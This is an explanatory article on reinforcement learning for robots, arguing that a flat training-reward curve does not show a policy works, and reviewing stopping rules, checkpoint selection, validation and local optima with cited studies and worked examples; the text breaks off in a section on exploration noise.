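# Why a plateau in training reward does not show that a robot controller works, and how to test it in simulation first

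## What a training reward curve records

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts the controller to make the numbers grow. In robotics, most of this happens in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot's body moves when its motors turn and its feet or fingers touch something. The trained controller is called a policy. It is a function, usually a neural network, from what the robot senses to what it does.

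Developers track training by plotting average reward against training time. The curve usually climbs and then flattens out. Many developers treat the flat stretch as a sign that the policy is ready, but whether they are right depends on where the reward values come from.

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), which presents a free software package for this kind of training, describes four steps: build a simulated environment that matches the real one, write the desired behaviour as a reward function, train a policy in simulation, and put it on the robot. According to the paper, training is good at finding policies that obtain reward, but the resulting behaviour is often unexpectedly odd. Developers therefore usually have to rewrite the reward function and train again.

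### From a single step to a curve

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) trains a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives an observation of 48 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the speed the user asked for, the position and speed of every joint, and the previous action. It returns an action of twelve numbers, one target position per joint. The simulator computes what the body does next, and the reward function turns the outcome into a single number, the reward for that step.

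An episode is one attempt, from a reset to success, failure or a time limit. The return is the cumulative reward of one episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step.

Learning alternates between collecting such data and changing the policy. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) made this kind of training much faster. The study simulated 4,096 four-legged robots side by side, and each took 24 steps, about half a second of simulated time, under a fixed policy. The algorithm then used all 98,304 samples for one policy update, which shifted the network's weights towards actions that had led to more reward. It made 1,500 updates in under twenty minutes. During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A long run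 leaves hundreds of checkpoints, and the developer will put one of them on the robot.

The return in the training log combines rewards earned by successive policies, so it does not measure the performance of any one of these checkpoints. In Rudin and colleagues' set-up, episodes last up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so the policy changes about forty times during a full-length episode.

The reward curve also includes the effect of exploration noise, the randomness that training adds to the policy's actions. A policy that always took its current best action would seldom find a better one. *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a learner that takes the best action it knows 80 per cent of the time for its first 100,000 steps and all of the time for the next 100,000. Developers normally remove the noise after training, so the curve describes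 a slightly different controller from the one that runs on the robot, and usually one that performs somewhat worse.

### What goes into the reward

The reward for a step is almost never a single measurement. It is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, in which each term $r_i$ measures one aspect of the movement and each weight $w_i$ sets how much that aspect counts. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to keep working when a leg motor fails. Their reward for the walking stage has seventeen terms, and these six give the flavour:

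| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match between commanded and actual velocity | $\exp(-\lVert c - v\rVert^2 / 0.25^2)$ | +1.0 |
| Match between commanded and actual turning rate | $\exp(-(\omega_{cmd} - \omega)^2 / \sigma)$ | +0.5 |
| Deviation from the desired body tilt | $\lVert g - g_{des}\rVert^2$ | −5.0 |
| Effort (joint torques) | $\sum \tau^2$ | −0.0001 |
| Change of action from one step to the next | $\sum (a_t - a_{t-1})^2$ | −0.01 |
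| Jerkiness of the target joint positions | $\sum (q_t - 2q_{t-1} + q_{t-2})^2$ | −0.1 |

This kind of reward gives partial credit, and none of its seventeen terms measures whether the robot completed its task. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.4 metres per second. A robot that walks at 0.3 receives 0.85 from the velocity term, and a robot that does not move at all still receives 0.08. The motionless robot also receives the full 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate, which is zero, and incurs almost no penalty for jerky movement.

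The designer chooses the reward weights, and therefore the scale of the curve. For four-legged robots, the weight on matching the commanded velocity is 1.0 for Zhong and colleagues, 1.5 in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), 2.0 in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) and 5.0 for Dowdy and Chagas Vaz. A return of 20 therefore can't be interpreted without the reward function that produced it. The scale can also change during a run. When the arm begins to move, Zhong and colleagues cut the velocity weight to 0.7 and double the penalty on tilt, which moves the curve even if the robot walks the same way. Zakka and colleagues set any negative total to zero, so in their package a bad step and a much worse one can both score zero.

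### Moving averages and plateaus

Single returns jump about too much to read, because the commands, the ground and the noise differ from episode to episode. Developers therefore plot a moving-average return, the mean over the last $W$ training episodes:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=k-W+1}^{k} G_i$$

A plateau is a stretch in which this average hardly changes from one window to the next, relative to its size:

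$$\frac{|M_k - M_{k-W}|}{|M_{k-W}|} < \varepsilon$$

If the average reward was 985 over the last 100 episodes and 980 over the 100 before them, it changed by about 0.5 per cent, which counts as a plateau when the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. A stopping rule ends training when logged figures like these meet a set condition.

The graph shows the plain sum of rewards, which is slightly different from what most algorithms optimise, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 per cent. *Evaluating RL Algorithms* points out the discrepancy and recommends evaluating with whatever measure suits the application.

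### Three questions about one curve

People draw three different conclusions from a flat reward curve: that the average reward has stopped changing, that the policy is the best one available, and that the robot does its task.

A flat training curve is direct evidence that the average reward has stopped changing. *Evaluating RL Algorithms* says that it also shows the algorithm has stopped learning, but this inference needs some care in robotics because many training set-ups make the task harder as the robot improves. Rudin and colleagues moved each simulated robot to steeper slopes and higher steps once it had crossed its current patch of ground, and found that a more capable policy could then show a lower total reward. In such a set-up, the robot may be improving steadily while the curve stays flat. They switched the mechanism off when they wanted to use reward to compare training runs.

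A reward curve can flatten at any height, so a plateau does not show that the policy is the best available. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained a humanoid robot to stand on one leg, then repeated the training with parts of the method removed. Two runs in which the policy received incomplete information about the robot's centre of mass levelled off with episodes lasting 382 and 416 steps out of a possible 500, while every other run reached between 465 and 490. Seen alone, either of the two weaker runs would have looked like an ordinary plateau. The cause here was a missing input, but learning can also settle at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy although a very different policy would receive more reward.

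Researchers use the height of a plateau as a reference for comparing algorithms. *WarpSAC* (2026), a paper on a learning algorithm, scales its scores on four humanoid walking tasks to a value of 40, the level that extended training reaches. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but that level could in principle be well short of what the robot can do.

Testing whether the robot does its task requires a success criterion. This is a yes-or-no condition on the simulator's physical state, such as where the robot and objects are and what is touching what, and it can be checked without using the reward. The success rate is the share of test episodes that meet the criterion. Rudin and colleagues counted a success when the robot crossed the terrain without its body touching anything. In Zakka and colleagues' test of a robot arm that turns a block, the block had to end within 3 centimetres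 of the goal and within 10 degrees of the desired orientation.

Two policies can have the same mean return but different success rates. Suppose a robot has to cross a room and is rewarded for speed. One policy walks slowly and always arrives. Another runs but falls on its first step in half of its attempts. If the robot receives no reward when it falls, and twice as much for a successful run as for a walk, the two policies have the same mean return.

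| Policy | Returns | Mean return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 in every episode | 100 | 100% |
| Fast | 0 in half the episodes, 200 in the other half | 100 | 50% |

A third policy might stand by the door and earn 100 per episode in posture reward. It would have the same mean return as the other two, but a success rate of zero. Averaged over long enough windows, all three reward curves would be flat at the same height.

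Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of their one-leg policy in simulation. They counted a trial as a clean hold only if the standing foot never hopped, the raised foot never came down, the robot did not fall and its body stayed close to the reference motion. Training reward levelled off, but the rate of clean holds kept swinging widely between neighbouring checkpoints and was essentially uncorrelated with reward. The checkpoint that balanced best was neither the last one nor the one with the highest reward, so anyone choosing from the reward curve would have picked a worse one. These results come from one training run on an unusually delicate task. The tests also used a different simulator from the training and added sensor noise, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of conditions and not from the reward.

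### Why it matters before the robot moves

A robot that falls in a simulator only has to be reset, but extensive trial-and-error learning can damage a real legged robot, as Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* when they set out to train one directly in the real world. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalized foot force partly to lower the risk of breaking hardware. They also set a very large penalty for reaching a joint's limits, because their earlier policies had reached them. Zhong and colleagues write that when a leg motor fails on a robot that carries an arm, the robot can lose its balance, drop objects, collide with things and endanger people nearby. A policy that never learned its task could cause any of these problems even when all the robot's motors work.

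Policies that have done well in simulation can also fall on a real robot. Zhong and colleagues first measured how often their simulated robot stayed on its feet over 1,000 randomised trials, then ran 180 trials on the real machine with leg joints deliberately weakened or locked. The real robot fell in 16 of them. In the hardest condition, placing an object on a 90-centimetre table with a locked joint, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials but placed the object in only 9. Staying upright and finishing the task are separate success criteria, and a developer has to choose which one to report.

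Developers also cannot simply try every checkpoint on the robot and keep the best. *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram four-legged robot, limits most of its hardware tests to between three and six trials per condition, partly because energetic movements wear out the mechanism. *RACE* (2026) describes the same problem for robot policies whose developers track training error instead of reward. The checkpoint with the lowest error may not work best, and finding the best one through real trials takes a great deal of robot time and human effort.

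So developers have to base their decision on computer results, and they disagree about how much a plateau should count. Some consider it a reasonable point to stop, since training that no longer raises the average reward mostly wastes computing time. Critics object that learning may be stuck at a local optimum, or that the policy may be reward hacking, which means earning high reward by behaviour the designer did not intend. Others propose measuring the success rate in simulation before any hardware run. Some critics of this proposal think ordinary trials in a single simulator are too easy to pass, and want a sim-to-sim test, in which the policy runs without retraining in a different physics simulator. Others question how well any simulated success rate predicts performance on the robot, given the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical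 machine.

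## The case for stopping when the average reward levels off

The moving-average return is an obvious measure for deciding when to stop training. It approximates the quantity that the algorithm optimises, and the training program already computes it. Once it stops rising, further training uses computer time without any visible gain.

The argument for stopping when the average reward levels off depends on a well-written reward, one where policies that score higher also do the task better. With such a reward, the plateau is a sensible time to stop and look at the result, even if it proves nothing about the robot. A developer who stops earlier gives up performance that more training would have delivered.

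The main alternative is to fix the length of training in advance, but fixed lengths are often too long or too short. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained policies on seven standard simulated tasks, 30 times each. They extended the training lengths specified by standard software by half, then marked the point at which each run had converged. For Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, runs converged on average a little before the middle of the original training length, so more than half of a standard run would have brought no further improvement. For the other six tasks, average convergence came after the original length had ended; for a simulated lunar lander, it came 28 per cent later than the original length. The convergence point also varied a good deal between runs of the same task. A rule that responds to the individual run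 should therefore do better than a fixed length, although the researchers identified convergence using later returns, which are not available when deciding whether to stop during training.

Written rules also make large experiments possible. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) wanted to know whether part of a robot's neural network stays the same as its task changes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, repeating this cycle 50 times in each of ten runs. That makes 1,500 training phases, too many to judge one by one, so a rule ended each phase when the return levelled off. A phase could last between 250 million and 1.5 billion simulated steps, so one that stopped at the first opportunity used a sixth of the maximum computing.

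A shared stopping rule can also make comparisons fairer. In *UniBYD*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to their own method for training robotic hands and to their rebuilt version of a competing method. Otherwise, they could have favoured their own method by training it for longer.

### Rules in use

The simplest rule is to stop training once the average return passes a set threshold. In a MathWorks tutorial on controlling the water level in a tank, training ends when the average return over 100 episodes rises above −355. The average may still be rising at that point, so this is not strictly a plateau rule. It also requires knowing in advance what return a good controller achieves.

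Jhunjhunwala and colleagues combine a threshold with a test for flatness. Let $\mu_2$ be the mean return of the latest 50,000 episodes, $\mu_1$ the mean of the 50,000 before them, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the returns in both windows together. A phase ends when all three of these conditions hold:

$$\mu_2 \ge 500, \qquad \frac{|\mu_2-\mu_1|}{|\mu_1|} \le 0.05, \qquad |\mu_2-\mu_1| \le \sigma$$

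The program starts checking them after 250 million steps. Every episode in this set-up lasts 1,000 steps, so that is 250,000 episodes, or five full windows.

The 5 per cent limit is loose. A return that grows by 4.9 per cent from each window to the next would pass, although at that pace it would double in about fifteen windows, roughly half the maximum length of a phase. The limit based on $\sigma$ is usually looser still, and only matters when $\sigma$ is below 5 per cent of the mean. With 50,000 independent episodes in each window, chance alone would typically move the two means apart by less than 1 per cent of $\sigma$, but the rule allows a difference of a whole $\sigma$.

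The remaining criterion, the minimum return, depends most on the task. Its default is 500, but the researchers chose a minimum for each behaviour and checked it by watching the simulated robot. If a phase did not reach the minimum within 1.5 billion steps, they considered it a failure, went back to the previous checkpoint and tried again with a new random seed, up to twice. A plateau at a low return therefore counted as a failure.

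Tian and colleagues use the slope of the reward curve to decide when to stop training. Their system, UniBYD, trains simulated hands with two, three or five fingers to handle objects, starting from recordings of human hands. Each training epoch is a round of collecting data and updating the policy, after which the program records the average reward. From epoch 150 onwards, it fits separate straight lines to the last 8, 32 and 64 averages. Training ends when all three lines have a slope of at most 0.0001 per epoch. The short window shows whether the reward is rising now, and the longer ones reduce the risk that a brief lull ends the run. A negative slope also meets the condition, so the rule does not distinguish a reward that has levelled off from one that is falling.

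According to Echevarrieta and colleagues, the training log in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, averages the reward over the last 100 episodes by default. The library's EvalCallback component can pause training every 10,000 steps, run the current policy for five test episodes and save it if it has the best average so far. These test episodes take extra computer time, but they all use the current policy. Scilab-RL, another software framework, stops training based on the success rate instead of the reward.

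### When a high average does imply success

The inference from reward to success is sound if the reward depends only on success. UniBYD's reward includes such a term, which before weighting is 20 points if the whole episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. If this were the entire reward, the success rate would be the mean return divided by 20, so an average of 16 would mean that the hand succeeded in 80 per cent of its episodes.

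Even then, the developer learns about success from the curve's height, not its flatness. A policy whose curve levels off at 4 fails four times out of five. Training on such a reward alone is also hard, because an untrained policy almost never succeeds and so gets almost no signal to learn from. UniBYD therefore begins by rewarding the hand for copying the demonstration.

A threshold can work with a more complicated reward as well, provided that a robot cannot reach it without doing the task. Suppose that a failed episode earns at most $G_{fail}$ and a successful one at most $G_{max}$, where $G_{max}$ is the larger. If the success rate is $p$, the mean return $M$ cannot exceed $p\,G_{max} + (1-p)\,G_{fail}$. Rearranging gives a minimum success rate:

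$$p \ge \frac{M - G_{fail}}{G_{max} - G_{fail}}$$

If failures earn at most 60 and successes at most 100, a mean return of 90 implies a success rate of at least 75 per cent, but a controller that always fails could still average 60.

The earlier example of a robot crossing a room shows how much depends on $G_{fail}$. The fast policy earned 200 when it arrived and nothing when it fell. If those are the most that successful and failed runs can earn, an average of 100 guarantees that the robot arrives at least half the time, and the fast policy arrives exactly half the time. But a robot that stands by the door can also earn 100 in posture reward. That raises $G_{fail}$ to 100, so an average of 100 no longer guarantees that the robot ever arrives.

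Developers seldom know $G_{fail}$, because they would have to find the most rewarding way to fail. The water tank is an easier case because, if the penalty mostly measures how far the water is from the desired level, a small total penalty means that the water stayed close to that level. For a walking robot, watching the policies in simulation is a reasonable substitute, as Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did. Watching showed how those policies reached the minimum return, but a later policy might reach it in another way. They also built a small physical version of their robot, but it only replayed joint angles recorded in simulation, so it did not test whether the policy could control a real machine.

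### What a moving average hides

The formula above requires the mean return of the policy the developer intends to use, but a moving average combines episodes from successive policies.

Suppose that the return rises steadily, so that episode $i$ earns $a + bi$. The mean of the last $W$ episodes is then

$$M_k = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}\bigl(a + b(k-j)\bigr) = a + b\left(k - \frac{W-1}{2}\right)$$

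A moving average over the last $W$ episodes lags the current return by $(W-1)/2$ episodes, which is 49.5 episodes for a window of 100 and about 25,000 for a window of 50,000. The lag does little harm while a policy improves. The graph understates the current return, and training may go on slightly longer than necessary.

The lag does more damage when a policy gets worse. Suppose a policy earns 1,000 per episode and an unlucky update cuts this to 500. When Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' rule is applied 5,000 episodes later, the latest window still contains 45,000 episodes from before the update, so its mean is 950. That is only 5 per cent below the previous window's mean and well above the minimum of 500. All three conditions hold, and training ends with a policy that earns about half of what the graph shows.

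In Echevarrieta and colleagues' experiments, averages from training data hid drops of this kind. The researchers measured the return of each successive policy separately and compared it with the average a developer would have seen during training. The training average was generally smoother and often rose more steadily than the true return. When it did fall, it tended to fall late or by too little. For the lunar lander and a simulated swimmer, averaging over more episodes sometimes moved the estimate further from the true return, because the extra episodes came from older policies that behaved differently.

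The effect of exploration noise can also change during a run. Tian and colleagues give the policy a small bonus for varied actions and reduce it to zero as training proceeds. If the actions become less random as a result, the average reward may rise even though the hand's typical movements have not improved.

A changing task can flatten the curve too, as Rudin and colleagues found when they moved their robots to harder terrain. In UniBYD, as in Zhong and colleagues' training, the reward itself changes. After epoch 150, its weights depend on the success rate over the last 100 training episodes:

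| Recent success rate | Weight on copying the demonstration | Bonus for a successful episode |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 1.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 36 |
| 70% or more | 0.2 | 60 |

The training program also reduces how far the object can stray from its intended path before the attempt counts as a failure. By the end, the limit is about a third of what it was at the start. If a policy becomes more precise at the same pace, its success rate could stay flat.

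Finally, the result of a flatness test depends on how the designer scaled the reward. UniBYD's limit of 0.0001 is absolute, so if the designer multiplies every reward by ten, every slope also grows tenfold and a curve that used to pass may fail, although the hand moves in the same way. A relative limit, such as 5 per cent, avoids this problem but is sensitive to constant rewards. Suppose the return rises from 100 to 120 between two windows, an increase of 20 per cent. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant reward of 1 per step gives every policy 1,000 more and leaves their order unchanged. But the return now rises from 1,100 to 1,120, an increase of 1.8 per cent, which counts as a plateau. A constant bonus for staying upright would have this effect on the curve of a robot that never falls.

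Random variation also limits how small a slope anyone can measure. If the epoch averages scatter around their trend with standard deviation $s$, a line fitted to $W$ of them has a slope with standard error

$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{W^3 - W}}$$

With a scatter of only 0.1, this comes to 0.015 for 8 epochs, 0.002 for 32 and 0.0007 for 64. Even the smallest is about seven times UniBYD's limit. On such a curve, the exact epoch at which training ends would depend partly on chance.

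### Does UniBYD's rule exhaust the policy's potential?

Tian and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that their three-window test ensures that the policy has "fully exploited its performance potential" before training stops.

DexMachina, the competing method rebuilt for the comparison, used the same simulator, tests and stopping rule as UniBYD. On tasks for two five-fingered hands, DexMachina succeeded in 25.33 per cent of test episodes and UniBYD in 57.67 per cent. An episode counted as a success only if the object stayed within 3 centimetres and 30 degrees of its intended path at every step. So the rule allowed DexMachina's training to end at less than half the success rate that the same hands reached with UniBYD.

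The rule may have correctly detected that DexMachina could not improve further. In that case, "potential" means only what one training method can achieve with one reward function. That is a much weaker claim, and it does little to help a developer judge whether the robot is ready.

The rule may also have stopped DexMachina too early, which would be unfair to it in a comparison with UniBYD. DexMachina's main reward is a product of exponential terms that shrink as errors grow, so it presumably cannot exceed 1 per step unless a weight scales it up. UniBYD's copying reward can total up to 11.8 per step for a five-fingered hand, before a penalty for energy use. The same proportional improvement would then produce a much smaller slope for DexMachina, and the absolute limit of 0.0001 would end its training sooner.

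The timing of the stopping rule is also a problem. Until epoch 150, UniBYD gives the policy a lot of help. The simulator blends the policy's actions with those from the demonstration, and an artificial force pushes the object towards its intended path. Both kinds of help shrink steadily and reach zero at epoch 150, when the stopping rule becomes active. At the first check, the 64-epoch window reaches back to epoch 87, when the demonstration still supplied 42 per cent of each action. If the reward falls as the help disappears, all three slopes could be negative, and training would end just as the policy begins to act without help.

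This evidently did not happen in every run. Tian and colleagues describe how a three-fingered hand learned to hold a doughnut. At epoch 100 it tried to use two fingers and often dropped the doughnut. At epoch 200 it was trying different combinations of fingers, and by epoch 400 it had learned to pinch the doughnut with two fingers and brace it with the third. The search for this grasp took much longer than 64 epochs, so a flat stretch of that length would be weak evidence that further training would not find a better one.

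UniBYD already keeps a more direct measure, a running success rate that it uses to set the reward weights, so stopping on that figure would have required no extra measurement. The figure is imperfect because the definition of success changes during training and 100 episodes are a small sample. At a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Still, the developer could at least have seen whether training was ending at 25 per cent or at 58.

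### Which checkpoint to keep

After training ends, the developer has to choose a checkpoint. Stable-Baselines3 keeps the last policy by default. The libraries Sample Factory and RL Games can keep the policy with the highest average reward over recent training episodes. The remaining option is validation, which means running separate test episodes during training and keeping the policy that scores best in them.

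Echevarrieta and colleagues compared these three methods on their seven tasks, which range from the lunar lander to simulated walking robots. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. To measure each policy's true performance, they ran it from 500 fixed starting states and averaged the returns. Every policy in a task had the same starting states, so none benefited from easier starts.

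They also measured how far a run had slipped from its best point, which they call degradation:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{best} - \text{last}}{\text{best} - \min(\text{last}, \text{mean})}$$

Here "best" and "last" are the returns of the best and the latest policy, and "mean" is the average return of all policies so far. If the best return is 1,000, the latest is 900 and the mean is 600, degradation is 100/400, or 0.25. Degradation is 0 when the latest policy is the best, and 1 when the latest policy is no better than the average.

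The comparisons from the converged part of training matter most for stopping rules, because this is where a plateau rule would end the run. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison in the converged phase | Low degradation (below 0.25) | Middle | High (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Validation beats training average | 86% | 88% | 91% |
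| Training average beats last policy | 58% | 68% | 90% |

Choosing the policy by validation gave clearly better results in every column. Choosing by the training average was better than keeping the last policy, but only slightly at low degradation. This makes sense because the training average smooths out the peaks that a developer would want to find.

These percentages show how often a method won, but not by how much. The last policy was usually fairly close to the best. The researchers divided each run into an early phase, a learning phase and a converged phase, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. In 20 of them, the last policy typically recovered at least three quarters of the distance between the worst and the best policy. The exception was the early phase of Ant, a four-legged robot. Keeping the last policy is reasonable for a task like the lunar lander, where median degradation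 was 0.02. The choice matters more for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, where the median was 0.44. The study did not include real robots, but degradation tended to be higher in the more complex simulations, which suggests that developers of real robots should take it seriously.

The results also lend some support to stopping early. In 15 of the 21 combinations, a typical run produced a policy as good as its latest one within the first three quarters of its training time so far. A developer who had kept the right checkpoint could have stopped sooner without ending up with a worse policy.

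Validation takes a moderate amount of extra computation. The researchers limited it to about 20 per cent of the computation used for training and ran only five test episodes per policy. Five episodes were enough to put the policies of a run in roughly the right order. The rank correlation with the order from 500 episodes averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. However, those figures cover whole training runs, including early policies that are easy to recognise as bad. Telling apart two good checkpoints on the same plateau is harder and may need more episodes. The researchers also chose the number of episodes and the computation limit because they worked best on these tasks, so validation might do slightly less well elsewhere. They tuned the training average in the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is still reasonably fair.

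Average reward can also mislead a developer who has to decide which of several runs to abandon. In successive halving, the developer starts many runs, drops the worse half at set times and gives the remaining runs more computing, until only one is left. Echevarrieta and colleagues tried this with the 30 runs of each task. When they represented each run by its last policy or by the one with the best training average, the procedure used more of its computing on poor policies than it would have with perfect information. Choosing the policy by validation brought the procedure closer to that ideal. Echevarrieta and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, but the results weaken the argument that reward-based stopping saves computing, since some of the computing saved may go to the wrong runs.

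All of these comparisons rank policies by return, not by whether the robot did its task. Validation episodes remove the lag, the mixture of old policies and the exploration noise, but they still score each policy with the designer's reward function. If standing by the door earns more reward than crossing the room, validation will select the checkpoint that stands by the door most reliably.

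## The objection that learning may be stuck at a local optimum

Even if a reward function ranks every policy correctly, training can end with a policy far worse than the best one. The algorithm only compares the current policy with slightly different ones, so it may settle at a local optimum. The reward curve then looks as flat as it would if training had found the best policy.

### A robot that learns to stand still

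In an invented example, a legged robot trains in episodes that last up to 1,000 steps and end early if it falls. It earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus 2 points per step for every metre per second of forward speed. Standing still for a full episode earns 1,000 points, and walking at 1 metre per second without falling earns 3,000, so the reward correctly favours walking.

An untrained robot cannot walk like that. Suppose its first attempt reaches 0.5 metres per second, which pays 2 points per step, and it falls after 100 steps. The episode earns 200, a fifth of what standing still pays. If the robot falls with probability $q$ at each step, its expected return at this speed is

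$$2\sum_{t=0}^{999}(1-q)^t = 2\cdot\frac{1-(1-q)^{1000}}{q}$$

This exceeds 1,000 only if $q$ is below about 0.16 per cent. A robot that lasts 100 steps on average has a $q$ of 1 per cent, so it would have to become about six times less likely to fall at each step before walking earned more reward than standing. That threshold is not very demanding, since a robot that just meets it still falls in four episodes out of five. But to reach it, training has to pass through policies that get less reward than standing.

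Moving more cautiously does not help. Suppose the risk of a fall is proportional to speed while the robot has no proper gait:

| Speed (m/s) | Chance of a fall per step | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 696 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 519 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 298 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 200 |

If the risk per step is $kv$ at speed $v$, the return near standstill is roughly $1000\,[1 + (2 - 500k)\,v]$. Standing still is a local optimum whenever $k$ exceeds 0.004, and $k$ is 0.02 in the table.

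So the robot learns to stop moving. The average return climbs as falls become rarer, then settles at 1,000, and the stopping rule ends training. The default minimum return of 500 that Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used would not prevent this, because 1,000 is above it. The log shows a smooth curve and full-length episodes even though the robot is standing still.

These figures assume that the algorithm maximises the plain sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward lost after a fall counts for less. Walking at 0.5 metres per second then earns more than standing if the risk of falling is below about 1 per cent, so the first attempt roughly breaks even. If the designer adds a penalty of 50 points for falling, the limit drops to about 0.67 per cent. The first attempt then earns less than standing, and learning can again get stuck there.

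### Why training follows the local slope

PPO and most other algorithms for training legged robots are policy-gradient methods. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected discounted return. Each update moves the weights a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction in which the return rises fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Policy gradient training stops making progress at a stationary point, where the gradient $\nabla J$ is zero. That point may be the best policy, a local optimum or a flat stretch between slopes. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call convergence to a stationary point the "folklore guarantee" for these methods. Even this guarantee requires a smooth objective and gradient estimates that are right on average.

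Their formula for a simple kind of policy, with a separate parameter for each action $a$ in each state $s$, shows why a small gradient is ambiguous:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ there. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from that action compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The product is close to zero if no action offers an advantage, or if good actions exist only in states the robot rarely visits. A standing robot spends almost no time in mid-stride, so a useful correction there barely changes the policy's weights.

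Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient can be almost zero while the policy is far from optimal. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at its far end. In each state, one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of about 600 states, they prove that the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, while the policy falls at least 75 points short of the best possible value. An estimate of the gradient from sampled episodes would almost always be zero, because random exploration hardly ever reaches the reward.

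### What the proofs of global optimality assume

Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, the gradients are exact, and episodes can start in every state. They leave open whether this is still true when episodes can start in only some states.

Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, has a stronger guarantee. With exact gradients, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of states or where episodes start. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, values range up to 100, and 20,000 updates are enough to come within 1 point. This is the best theoretical reply to the objection, but exact gradients are hard to obtain. Computing one requires knowing the advantage of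 actions the robot has never tried, and in practice the robot can only estimate those advantages by trying the actions.

For policies that can't represent every behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy. One bound, for policies much simpler than a deep network, contains the term $\sqrt{e/(1-\gamma)^3}$, leaving out constants, where $e$ combines errors from sampling and from the policy's limited form. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an $e$ of 0.01 makes this term 100, which is the entire range of possible values, so the bound rules nothing out.

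Exploration is not the only obstacle. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with only two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and each move between them costs 2. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. For an agent that starts on the left, the total discounted cost works out as

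$$C(\theta) = \frac{1 + (1+\gamma)\theta - 3\gamma\theta^2}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost is 10 at $\theta = 0$, rises to about 13.3 at $\theta = 0.35$ and falls to 2 at $\theta = 1$. It rises at first because an agent that goes right only occasionally keeps incurring the cost of moving back and forth. A policy that starts below 0.35 therefore ends up at "always left", where the cost is five times the minimum.

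The trap comes from using one parameter for both states. Starting from "always left", the sensible improvement is to stay put on either side, but that requires a different action in each state, which a single shared parameter does not allow. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is a global optimum if the available policies always include such an improvement, if each single-step improvement problem has no false optimum, and if the starting states cover every state an optimal policy visits. Linear policies for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering, meet these conditions.

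A neural network that controls a legged robot generally does not meet the conditions of these proofs. It uses the same weights in every state, so nothing guarantees that it can represent each improvement. Episodes typically start from a few poses, not from every point of every possible stride. The training program estimates gradients from samples, and the robot's sensors reveal only part of its state. Neither the proofs nor a flat reward curve can therefore establish whether a given robot's training is stuck at a local optimum.

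### Exploration that dries up

A robot leaves a local optimum only if exploration noise happens to produce better behavior. In a typical set-up, the network outputs a mean for each action, and training draws the actual action from a bell curve around it. The standard deviation usually starts at 1, and training adjusts it along with the other parameters. For the standing robot, large random movements cause falls, so training reduces the noise.

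Suppose a joint has to move at least one unit in a particular direction to begin a step. With a standard deviation of 1, about one sample in six does this. At 0.5 it is one in 44, and at 0.25 about one in 32,000. In a real step, several joints must move in coordination over many time steps, so the actual odds are much worse.

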